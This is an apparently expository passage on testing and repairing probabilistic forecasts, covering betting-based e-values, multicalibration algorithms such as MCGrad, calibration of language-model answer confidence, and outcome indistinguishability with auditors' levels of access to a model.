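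The main advantage of e-values is that the tester can check them at any time. Most standard tests require the tester to fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who checks the p-value every week and stops when it drops below 0.05 will raise too many false alarms. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms up to 15% of the time when the tester could stop early. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across all checks combined, so a hospital could check its risk model each morning and stop using it as soon as the e-value passed a chosen threshold.

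The drawback of e-values is lower power, so an e-value is less likely than a standard test to detect a real error with the same number of cases. This may not matter much in practice, since Henzi and Ziegel found that the two methods led to the same conclusions about a set of rain forecasts.

Their e-values were designed to compare two forecasters, which is harder than showing that one of them is wrong. For the Brier score, the bet is again priced halfway between the two forecasts. A rival who says 0.9 has a better Brier score than a forecaster who says 0.7 only if the true rate is above 0.8. Showing that takes about 82 type A questions, while showing that the true rate is not 0.7 takes about 26.

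### Weather forecasts in Germany

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel ran betting tests on forecasts for 22 German weather stations. They statistically corrected the output of a European weather model using data up to 2008, then tested the corrected forecasts on about 1,900 later days per station. The forecasts covered temperature, wind gusts and precipitation one, two and three days ahead.

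These forecasts assign probabilities to a whole range of possible values, so instead of buying or selling one contract, the bettor bets on the percentile of the forecast at which the observed value will fall. If the forecast gave a 90% chance of gusts below 60 km/h, a gust of exactly 60 km/h is at the 90th percentile. When forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the observations fall in each tenth of the percentile scale. The bettor looks at where past observations fell and bets that the next one will follow the same pattern.

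The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin, in northern Germany, show why it helps to watch the record as it grows. At the end of 2011 the bettor's e-value was above 10 million. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until about then, and were biased in the other direction afterwards. The bettor kept betting on the old bias and finished with almost nothing. Over the full period the two biases cancelled out, so the percentiles look almost evenly spread.

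By Ville's inequality, a calibrated forecaster has at most a one in ten million chance of ever producing an e-value this high. Arnold and colleagues tested 66 series of one-day forecasts. If all 66 were calibrated, the chance that any would produce such an e-value would be at most 66 in ten million, so the result is strong evidence of miscalibration even if it was picked from 66.

The path of the e-value over time can also help locate a fault. For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, the bettor gained in the first half of most years but not in the second. Temperatures were often higher than forecast from January to June and roughly as forecast from July to December. The statistical correction missed this pattern because it treated April to September as one season and October to March as another. Dividing the year differently would fix this. A single calibration score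 for the whole period would not have revealed the pattern.

### Forecasts made several steps ahead

Testing a forecaster by betting against it is harder when outcomes take longer to arrive. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation three months ahead, every month. When the February forecast appears, the outcome of the January forecast is still unknown, so the bettor can't yet reinvest any winnings from January.

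Arnold and colleagues solve this by splitting the forecasts into separate sequences, in this case three. The first contains the forecasts made in January, April, July and October, the second starts in February, and the third starts in March. The bettor puts a third of its money into each sequence. Within a sequence, each bet is settled before the next one begins. The overall e-value is the average of the three sequences' e-values.

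This average no longer has the full protection of Ville's inequality, because a tester watching all three sequences could use the latest inflation figures to guess how an open bet was likely to turn out, and decide when to stop based on that guess. To restore the guarantee, the tester averages the highest value reached by each sequence and divides the result by 2.718 × ln(h), where h is the number of steps ahead. The divisor is about 3 for three-month forecasts and 6.8 for twelve-month forecasts. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 20, the average peak for twelve-month forecasts must therefore reach about 135 instead of 20.

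In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) used this method on inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They built nine forecasting models, from simple averages to machine learning, and re-estimated them every month using only the data up to that point. They compared the e-values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether the percentiles in the full record are evenly spread.

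The e-values detected several failures that the standard test missed. One model summarised about twenty economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the euro area gave an e-value close to 1 for most of the period from 2010. In late 2022 the e-value began to rise, eventually reaching about 10 million. The model had been too confident during the surge in inflation after the pandemic. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.815 on the full record, which is no evidence of a problem, because the long calm period outweighed a short, serious failure that surely matters more to a central bank.

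The same model's one-month forecasts for the United States were too cautious in the 1990s, and the e-value rose to about 10,000. In the early 2000s they became too confident. The bettor was still betting that they were too cautious, so it lost money even though the forecasts were still miscalibrated. From 2010 they seem to have been roughly calibrated. The 1990s peak is valid evidence that the forecasts were not always calibrated, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust the model today. A new bettor starting with 1 unit would be a better test of that.

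In other cases the standard test found evidence of miscalibration where the e-values showed little. For example, one of the simplest models predicted that inflation would stay where it was, and the standard test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005 for its longer-range US forecasts. The betting test may have missed real miscalibration, because it loses power when it divides the record into many short sequences. In the euro area there were at most 175 monthly forecasts, so a twelve-month test had fewer than 15 per sequence. But the standard test is also questionable here, because it assumes that the cases are independent, and two six-month forecasts made a month apart share five months of the same economic surprises. Neither result settles whether the longer-range forecasts were calibrated.

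If a forecaster keeps updating its forecast of a distant event, a bettor can also bet on how the forecast will change. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) describes a game in which the bettor buys at today's forecast and sells at tomorrow's. For example, a bettor who thinks the 7% forecast that the rate of colds will halve by 2040 is too low could buy at 0.07 and sell at 0.09 if the forecaster raised its estimate to 9% next year. This game could expose a forecaster whose estimates keep drifting in a predictable direction, but not one that stuck to 7% until 2040, because the bettor would always sell at the price it had paid.

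### When the bettor fails

A bettor's failure to profit is only weak evidence that a forecaster is good, though its success is strong evidence against the forecaster. A failed bettor may lack the information that separates good forecasts from bad ones, or it may still be betting on a fault after the forecaster has replaced it with the opposite one. More generally, Derr and Williamson point out that bad forecasts can pass any number of fair tests.

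A bettor can be right about a forecaster's fault and still lose money by betting too much. Suppose a bettor realises that 0.7 is too low for type A questions but believes that the true rate is 0.99 when it is really 0.9. If it bets to grow its money as fast as possible given that belief, it multiplies its money by 1.41 when the event happens and by 0.033 when it doesn't. Its money then shrinks by about 3% per question on average. A bettor who bought only one contract each time, and had enough money to survive a bad start, would have made 0.2 per question on average.

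A tester can reduce this risk by splitting the starting money between several bettors with different strategies. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if all the bettors used the same data. If nine of ten bettors lose everything, the tenth must multiply its share by 200 to bring the total to 20. That takes about 46 type A questions instead of 26. Because a successful bettor's money grows exponentially, splitting the starting money between a thousand bettors raises the number only to about 85.

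Testing for many possible faults at once is therefore practical, at least when the errors are large and the outcomes arrive quickly. But the tester still has to think of the betting strategies and have the information they require.

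## Multicalibration, or calibration on many groups at once

A forecaster is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a stated list, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. Suppose people in a disadvantaged community repay loans less often than other people. A bank's model could give every member the same low probability of repaying, equal to the community's average rate. The model would be calibrated on the community, but the bank would refuse loans to members who are very likely to repay, along with the rest. If the list of groups also includes members with steady incomes and savings, the model has to give them higher probabilities.

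### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define two conditions for a given list of groups and a tolerance α. Multiaccuracy, the weaker condition, requires the average forecast in each group to be within α of the average outcome. Multicalibration applies the same requirement to each forecast value separately, so among the cases in a group that received forecast v, the event must happen with a frequency within α of v.

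An AI can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. For example, an AI might give a probability of 0.9 on half of its questions, where the event happens 60% of the time, and 0.1 on the other half, where it happens 40% of the time. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5, so the AI is multiaccurate if every group on the list contains the same mix of questions. But a bettor who sees the forecasts can sell contracts at 0.9 and buy them at 0.1, earning 0.3 per contract on average. The AI's Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

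Multicalibration rules out this bettor, because a bettor's average profit on any set of cases equals the gap between forecast and frequency in those cases. A "cell" is the set of cases in one group at one forecast level. A multicalibrated forecaster has no large cell with a gap above α.

A forecast value that appears only twice in a group can't be checked, so the definition lets up to a share α of each group break the rule. It also helps to set a minimum group size γ, as a share of all cases. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each listed group must make up at least 1% of cases, and for at least 95% of each group, the forecasts at every level must be within 5 percentage points of the truth.

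Some researchers use a definition that is more lenient towards small groups. In *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) multiply each group's expected calibration error by the group's share of all cases, and require the result to be no more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up a tenth of cases can have an error of 0.1, and a group that makes up a hundredth meets the requirement whatever its forecasts are. A hospital's choice of definition therefore matters to patients with rare conditions.

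### The repair algorithm

A developer can make an existing forecaster multicalibrated without retraining it. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a set of cases with known outcomes and works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the forecasts into levels, for example ten of equal width.
2. In each cell, compare the average forecast with the frequency of the event.
3. If a large enough cell has a gap above the tolerance, add the gap to every forecast in that cell. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
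4. Repeat with the new forecasts until no such cell is left.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap, so a correction in one cell can create a gap in another. For example, raising the forecasts for women over 60 also changes the average forecast for women and for people over 60, and it moves some cases to a different level.

The corrections can't go round in circles, though, because each one lowers the Brier score. Suppose a cell contains a share g of all cases, and the event frequency there exceeds the average forecast by a (a negative number if the forecasts are too high). Adding a to a forecast p reduces its squared error by

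(y − p)² − (y − p − a)² = 2a(y − p) − a².

The average of y − p over the cell is a, so the average reduction in the cell is 2a² − a² = a². Over all cases, the Brier score falls by g × a². Moving a forecast of 1.1 back to 1 brings it closer to any possible outcome, so step 3's limits can only increase the reduction. Since the Brier score can't fall below 0, the algorithm must stop.

For the AI that answers 0.7 to all 1,000 questions, the algorithm needs only two shifts. Type A questions make up half the total and have a gap of 0.2, so raising their forecasts to 0.9 lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, from 0.21 to 0.19. Lowering the type B forecasts to 0.5 then reduces the score to 0.17 and leaves no gap in either group.

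The worst case could take many more shifts. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, there are ten levels, each group contains at least 5% of cases, and the algorithm ignores cells with less than 1% of their group. The smallest cell it could correct has 0.05% of all cases, so each shift lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000005. Starting from a Brier score of 0.21, the algorithm could need up to 42,000 shifts. Multiaccuracy would take at most 420, because each shift applies to a whole group.

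The proof assumes that the developer knows the true gap, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from a sample. If the true gap is a and the developer shifts the forecasts by b, the average squared error in the cell falls by a² − (a − b)². Any shift in the right direction by less than twice the true gap therefore reduces the error. But if the true gap is 0 and the estimate is only noise, the shift raises that error by b².

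### Who chooses the groups

A claim that a forecaster is multicalibrated means little without the list of groups. For example, the AI that answers 0.7 to everything fails multicalibration only if the list separates the two question types.

The list can contain only subsets that are identifiable in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A might still complain that the forecaster was far more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's, but nobody could have picked out those days a year earlier.

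Someone still has to decide which identifiable groups matter. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, chose between 10 and 20 groups for each of the nine datasets in their study, such as Black women in census records and product reviews containing the word "book". Companies may find the choice harder. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups were relevant to their models. The right list can also change with laws and company policies.

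Any list of groups may also leave out one that nobody thought of. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) look for such groups by clustering cases that the model represents in similar ways. They then fit a separate correction for each cluster, while keeping it close to the correction for all cases. Across six tabular datasets, their method matched or improved on the Brier scores of strong methods that apply one correction to all cases. But it can find only distinctions that the model has learned, and it doesn't guarantee calibration on any particular group.

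### How much data small groups need

A more detailed list of groups leaves fewer cases in each. Suppose a hospital divides the records of 10,000 patients by sex, five age bands, four regions and ten diagnoses. That makes 400 groups with an average of 25 patients each. If the true risk in a group is 0.5, the observed frequency among 25 patients will typically be off by about 0.1. Adjusting correct forecasts to match such frequencies would raise their average squared error by about 0.01.

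The repair algorithm also divides each group by forecast level, which would leave two or three patients per cell. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 patients per cell. With ten levels and 400 groups, the hospital would need records of 1.6 million patients.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and minor terms, a sufficient number of cases is

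log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

The number of groups has little effect on the requirement because it enters through a logarithm. Halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples the requirement, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Calibrating on many large groups can therefore be practical even when calibrating on a few tiny ones is not.

The algorithm also chooses each cell after looking at the data. If it keeps searching the same sample, it will eventually find gaps that are due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a check that adds noise and reports a cell's frequency only if the gap is large. A simpler solution is to keep some cases out of the model's training and use them for the repair. On one credit dataset, Hansen and colleagues found that reusing the training data instead raised the calibration error of the worst group by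 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

Sometimes a tester doesn't have all the outcomes. For example, a hospital may know which patients it has diagnosed with a disease, but not which of the others have it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that a tester can still estimate the gaps if the overall rate of the disease is known. Suppose 30% of all patients have the disease, and 10% of the diagnosed patients are in a certain cell. Then about 3% of all patients are in the cell and have the disease. If the cell contains 5% of all patients, about 60% of the patients in it have the disease, so a forecast of 0.5 there is about 0.1 too low.

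This calculation assumes that the diagnosed patients are typical of everyone with the disease. That is doubtful in many hospitals, because people with severe symptoms are more likely to get a diagnosis.

### Functions instead of lists

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle unlisted groups better by replacing the list with a class of functions. Each function uses a case's recorded features to determine whether the case belongs to a group. For example, the class could contain every group defined by the values of four yes-or-no features. With 50 features to choose from, there are about 3.7 million such groups, including many that nobody would have thought to list. Going from 20 groups to 3.7 million requires only about five times as much data, as long as the smallest group stays the same size.

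The main difficulty is computation. Checking millions of groups one at a time is slow, so a practical method needs a learning algorithm that can find a group with a large gap without checking each one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making a forecaster multicalibrated over a class of functions is essentially as hard as this search, which is believed to be intractable in the worst case for some classes. The functions that define the groups can also use only the recorded features.

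MCGrad, the tool Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, searches with decision trees. A tree splits the cases by their features and current forecasts, so each branch ends in something like a cell, such as users over 40 in Brazil with forecasts between 0.2 and 0.3. MCGrad fits trees to the forecaster's errors, corrects the forecasts, and then fits new trees using the corrected forecasts as an input. It stops when another round no longer improves the forecasts on held-out cases. If even the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original forecasts unchanged. The developer has to specify features, such as age and country, but not groups.

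Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues tested it on 27 live models that already used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one S-shaped curve to all the forecasts, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24. On a second platform, it improved the logarithmic score of 88.7% of 120 models and the expected calibration error of 86.0%. The median model's calibration error fell by more than half, but its logarithmic score improved by only 1.4%. In the worst tenth of models, calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blame engineers' mistakes in setting up the data.

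These results are good evidence that MCGrad is useful, but weaker evidence about multicalibration itself. The published results for live models don't include calibration within groups. On the second platform, Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with uncalibrated models, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of the improvement. The comparison with Platt scaling is more informative because it shows a gain beyond ordinary recalibration. That gain varied a lot, with Brier scores falling by 0.45%, 1.6% and 7.2% in the three models that had published scores.

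### When the repair is worth doing

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets. They compared the resulting models with the originals and with models recalibrated by ordinary methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve to all the forecasts. The table gives some of their results as the calibration error of the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of expected calibration error that does not use bins.

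| Task and model | Original | Isotonic regression | Best group repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The simple neural network was already fairly well calibrated in every group, and the repair's small advantage is no larger than the noise. This was the usual result for well-calibrated models on tabular data. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical model that tends to be badly calibrated, improved a lot with the repair, but isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement. The repair was more useful on language and image data, where it reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. In one, on images of tissue that may contain tumours, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

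The repair worked well only with carefully chosen settings, which could take hours to find. It also used cases the original model could have learned from. On a dataset of mortgage applications, minimising the worst group's error lowered accuracy by about 2%. This doesn't contradict the proof that each shift lowers the Brier score, because the proof leaves out what the model loses by training on fewer cases.

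Tax and colleagues dispute both that isotonic regression is competitive and that multicalibration reduces accuracy. They tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using a very large, automatically generated set of groups. It reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with about 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original repair algorithm. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm. MCGrad also improved the average logarithmic score.

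Differences in metric, dataset size and starting model help reconcile the two studies. Tax and colleagues measure the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, so the same gap counts for more in a larger dataset. Their largest datasets have 3.2 million records, while the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study has about 200,000. On the medical visits data, which is in both studies and has only about 11,000 records, MCGrad reduced the error by just 2.8%. Tax and colleagues also started from logistic regression, a simple model that adding decision trees would probably improve even without the aim of calibrating it on groups.

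Group repair therefore seems most worthwhile when data is plentiful and the original model is simple or poorly calibrated. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary recalibration first, then checking the worst group's error. This is sensible because isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, is fast and has no settings to tune.

There is less evidence from medicine, where the stakes are higher. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others, which found that a system for identifying high-risk patients had calibration errors that differed by racial group. They also cite a 2021 study by Barda and others on improving the calibration of prediction models in subpopulations, but note that practical studies before theirs had used small models or only one or two datasets. Hospitals can't rely on Meta's results alone, because MCGrad's protection against making forecasts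 worse depends on held-out cases that resemble future ones, and Tax and colleagues warn that it may fail when the population changes.

### Groups based on a language model's reasoning

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer is a new source of groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used this reasoning to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They tested the method on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of questions. They grouped the answers by topic, such as computer security, and by features of the reasoning that a second language model identified, such as expressing uncertainty or revising an earlier claim.

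One example from Fedorova and colleagues closely resembles the AI that answers 0.7 to everything. After a repair based on topics alone, they looked at computer security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%. The average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the forecasts looked calibrated. But when the reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the figures imply fewer than 90 answers and the case was picked as an illustration.

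The Brier scores on held-out questions show how much the extra groups helped overall.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

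Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four datasets, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone, which suggests that the errors depended more on how the model reasoned than on the subject. But ordinary recalibration accounted for most of the total improvement. On MMLU it lowered the score by 0.096, and all the groups together lowered it by another 0.025. This supports the advice to try recalibration first.

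Adding groups does not always improve the forecasts. Fedorova and colleagues analyse a version of the repair algorithm that makes the most valuable correction first, so an extra group can change the order of the corrections and occasionally lead to a worse result. They prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if one of them offers a more valuable correction than the existing groups at some step, or still has a gap at the end.

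The written reasoning only has to be related to the errors, and stay related to them, even if it isn't an honest account of how the model reached its answer. If a later version of the model expresses uncertainty differently, a developer may need new groups and new data. The repair also needs examples from the subject where people will use it, since one based on trivia questions may not work for politics. A developer can get such examples for exam questions by checking answers against a key, but has to wait for the events when the forecasts are about elections or wars.

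## Outcome indistinguishability and the auditor's access

A patient with a 70% chance of surviving for five years will either survive or not, and nobody can repeat the case to measure how often the patient survives. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what such a number can mean. It could describe a type of patient, so that 70% of people with the same age and tumour shape survive. This works for a program that uses only a few facts about each patient. But if the program also uses the patient's genome, no two patients in its data may be alike, leaving no group in which to measure a survival rate. Alternatively, each patient could have a true probability of survival, with the outcome drawn at random according to it. But outcomes alone can't show whether this patient's true probability was 0.7 or whether all true probabilities are 0 or 1.

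Dwork and colleagues therefore compare outcomes instead of probabilities. Suppose someone takes a set of patient records and replaces each real outcome with a random draw, using the forecast as the probability of survival. The forecasts meet this standard if a tester can't tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

### The definition

A forecaster p satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in a stated class,

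|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here x is a case drawn at random from a population, such as a hospital's patients, and y is its real outcome. The simulated outcome ỹ is 1 with probability p(x), the forecast for that case. A test is a program that takes a case and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access the test has to the forecaster. The tolerance ε is the largest allowed gap between how often the test returns 1 on real outcomes and on simulated ones.

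A forecaster passes a test if the test returns 1 equally often for real and simulated outcomes. A result of 1 does not itself indicate a pass. For example, a test might return 1 whenever a patient is over 60 and died.

The AI that answers 0.7 to all 1,000 questions passes a test that returns 1 whenever the event happens, because that test returns 1 on 70% of questions with both real and simulated outcomes, a gap of 0. Another test returns 1 only if the question is type A and the event happens. It returns 1 on 45% of questions with real outcomes (half of 90%) and 35% with simulated outcomes (half of 70%), a gap of 0.1. The AI therefore fails if the class includes this test and ε is below 0.1.

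Every such test is also a bettor. Dwork and colleagues show, in slightly different notation, that the gap, before taking its absolute value, equals the average of

(y − p(x)) × (A(x, 1; p) − A(x, 0; p)).

The second factor can be 1, 0 or −1 and doesn't depend on the real outcome, so the formula gives the average profit of a bettor who buys one contract, makes no trade or sells one contract, depending on the case. For the type A test, the bettor buys a contract on each type A question and earns 0.2 on average. Type A questions are half of the total, so the profit is 0.1 per question overall. Outcome indistinguishability therefore means that no bettor in a certain class can gain more than ε per case on average.

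A small gap per case can add up over many cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that a gap of at most ε/m on single cases guarantees a gap of at most ε for a tester who sees m cases at once, if the tests are no larger and can query the forecaster. For example, keeping the gap below 0.0005 for one patient file keeps it below 0.05 for a tester with 100 files.

The definition gives meaning to a set of forecasts as a whole, but very little to any single forecast. Suppose the patient is one of 10,000 and their forecast changes from 0.7 to 0.1. For a test that uses only cases and outcomes, the gap changes by at most 0.6/10,000 = 0.00006. The standard therefore only partly solves the problem of the unrepeatable case, since it removes the need for groups of identical patients but still evaluates forecasts only on average.

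Dwork and colleagues reject the stricter standard of comparing the forecasts with nature's own probabilities, because nobody ever sees them, if they exist at all. And where those probabilities are all 0 or 1, a single simple test would force the forecaster to match them almost exactly, which is often impossible.

### The medical board

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which it has. There are four levels of access:

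1. With no access, the board sees only the patients' files and the outcomes.
2. With sample access, it also sees the program's forecast for each of these patients.
3. With oracle access, it can ask the program for a forecast for any patient, real or invented.
4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

Each level of access includes the powers of the one before. For example, a board with oracle access can get the forecast for the patient it is reviewing by querying the forecaster once.

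No access corresponds to multiaccuracy (correct average forecasts in every group), and sample access corresponds to multicalibration (calibration within every group). Each group defines a test that returns 1 if the patient is in the group and the event happens. The gap is then the group's share of all patients multiplied by the error in its average forecast. For multicalibration, the test also checks that the forecast has a particular value. Conversely, each test defines two groups, the patients for whom it would return 1 if the event happened and those for whom it would return 1 if the event did not happen.

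The tolerances differ because a group can be small. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its average forecast is off by 0.1, the gap is 0.005. If the patients in the group who receive one particular forecast make up 0.05% of all patients, an error of 0.1 in that forecast produces a gap of 0.00005. A board that wants to protect small groups must therefore set a very small ε.

### How large a forecaster must be

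Dwork and colleagues also ask how complex a forecaster must be to pass. They measure complexity by size, the number of elementary logic operations in the circuit that computes the forecast. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of questions a test may ask, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and c is a constant that may differ between rows.

| Access | Corresponding standard | Size known to be enough |
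|---|---|---|
| None | Multiaccuracy | about s/ε² |
| Sample | Multicalibration | about s/ε² |
| Oracle | None | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | None | d^(2^(c/ε²)), if tests may grow polynomially with the code |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated nature is. Even if a disease followed laws that no computer could work out, a forecaster of the stated size would still pass.

The proof uses a version of the repair algorithm for multicalibration, with tests in place of cells. The algorithm starts with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. Each correction moves the forecasts in the direction of a successful test's bets, by half the size of the gap, and reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and nature's probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. This average is at most 0.25 at the start, so with ε = 0.1 the algorithm makes at most 33 corrections.

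With no access or sample access, each correction adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic to the forecaster. After 33 corrections, the forecaster is about 100 times the size of the largest test. With oracle access, the tests query the forecaster, so each correction must include many copies of the previous forecaster. If a test makes ten queries, the forecaster can grow 21-fold with each correction, and 33 corrections could make it more than 10⁴³ times the size of the largest test, which is too large for any computer to run.

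The s/ε² figure for sample access applies when ε is the tolerance for the test's gap. If ε is instead the tolerance for calibration errors, all known ways of achieving multicalibration have a higher complexity, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) note in *Supersimulators*. Under one common definition, the complexity is s/ε⁴. With ε = 0.1, that is a hundred times s/ε², ignoring constants, but still far less than the complexity of passing with oracle access.

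*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) explores a consequence of the construction for code access, which is that a forecaster can pass tests far larger than itself. For any pattern of yes-or-no outcomes, there is a forecaster of some size s for which even tests of size s¹⁰⁰ have a gap of at most 0.1. If a test of that size has a larger gap, the developer can build the test into the forecaster, which makes the forecaster larger and more accurate. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the forecaster eventually reaches a size at which no such test remains.

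Earlier proofs that seemed to rule this out fixed the size before choosing the outcomes. Here the right size depends on the outcomes, and it could be as large as n to the power 10³⁰⁰, where n is the number of bits that describe a case. The result is useless for building forecasters, but it shows that an auditor may fail to find a forecaster's faults even with much more computing power than the forecaster has.

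### Why oracle access makes passing costly

Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that even a better construction could not always avoid the enormous sizes needed for oracle access. They describe outcomes that only a very slow program can forecast well enough to pass the tests, even though every test is fast.

The example uses groups of people who all know each other, called cliques. Counting large cliques is slow, but it is faster for anyone who can already count cliques one person smaller. They can count cliques of four by counting the cliques of three among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by four. If four people all know each other and nobody else, each has one clique of three among their acquaintances, so the total is 4, and dividing by 4 gives the correct answer of 1.

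Suppose each case describes a network of acquaintances, and its outcome is a yes-or-no fact about the number of cliques of a certain size. The first test checks the outcomes for the smallest cliques directly. Each later test checks the outcomes for slightly larger cliques by asking the forecaster about the cliques from the previous test and applying the shortcut. The tests stay fast because the forecaster does the difficult computation. To pass them all, it must be able to count the largest cliques.

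The forecaster may be wrong on a few cases, which could cause errors in the tests that rely on it. The tests therefore use a known method that recovers the right count from answers about random networks, even if some of those answers are wrong.

For cliques of 30 in a network of n people, each test takes about n³ steps, while counting the cliques takes about n²⁴ steps with the methods that Dwork and colleagues cite. With 100 people, each test takes roughly a million steps and the counting takes roughly 10⁴⁸. No forecaster substantially faster than the counting could keep the gap below 1 in 3,000 on all 30 tests.

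This result assumes that no much faster way to count cliques exists. A method whose number of steps did not grow steeply with the size of the clique would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version from the weaker assumption that some problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory take too long to solve, even with random choices (BPP ≠ PSPACE). But that version applies only to much smaller gaps, and no fast program can produce its outcomes.

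### Should auditors be able to query the model?

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a risk model, such as one that courts use, instead of seeing only its past forecasts. For the clique outcomes, a fairly small forecaster can pass every test of a given size that uses only past forecasts (sample access), but no forecaster that small can pass every test of about the same size that can also query it (oracle access). Queries can therefore reveal faults that past forecasts don't, at least to an auditor with limited computing power.

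The theorem supports letting auditors query the model, but less strongly than the policy claim might suggest. It shows that such faults can exist but doesn't show that they are common in models for hospitals or courts. The tests also rely on a known link between the answers to different cases. An inherited disease could provide a similar link if an auditor could work out a child's risk from the program's forecasts for the parents. Where no such links exist, or the auditor doesn't know about them, the theorem gives no reason to expect queries to reveal more.

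Oracle access gives the board an advantage over sample access only if the board can ask follow-up questions about a case after seeing it. Dwork and colleagues prove that queries add nothing to sample access if the board makes them, takes notes and loses access before it sees a patient's file and outcome. For every possible set of notes, there is a test of the same size that has those notes built in and needs no queries.

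In practice, early queries might still save the board a lot of work. Notes that are 1,000 bits long have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for a board without queries to try. The proof treats the tests for all these versions as available, but a real auditor has to find the right one.

The board still needs outcomes even if it can query the program. It can ask about an invented patient, but that patient will never survive or die, so the answer is useful only for checking forecasts about real patients. The theorem shows that queries can be more useful than records, but it doesn't show that code can be more useful than queries, so it gives no separate reason to demand the program's code.

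Other papers reach conclusions about auditors' access without relying on this theorem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also argues that AI audits should include query access at a minimum, because queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that auditors need more, because access to a model's inner workings allows stronger attacks on it and information about its development helps auditors design better tests. The two positions are compatible because the first paper treats query access only as a minimum.

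The theory fits hospital risk models better than it fits language-model forecasters. It assumes that cases are drawn at random from one population and that the forecaster gives the same answer whenever it sees the same case. A language model that searches the web may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and next year's questions about wars may not resemble this year's.

### Outcomes that only look random

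A forecaster can pass every efficient test without providing useful information about individual outcomes. Dwork and colleagues imagine that nature has fixed every outcome in advance, with the event certain in half of the cases and impossible in the other half. If no efficient program can tell the two halves apart, a forecaster that always predicts 0.5 will pass, because no such program could distinguish the real outcomes from coin flips.

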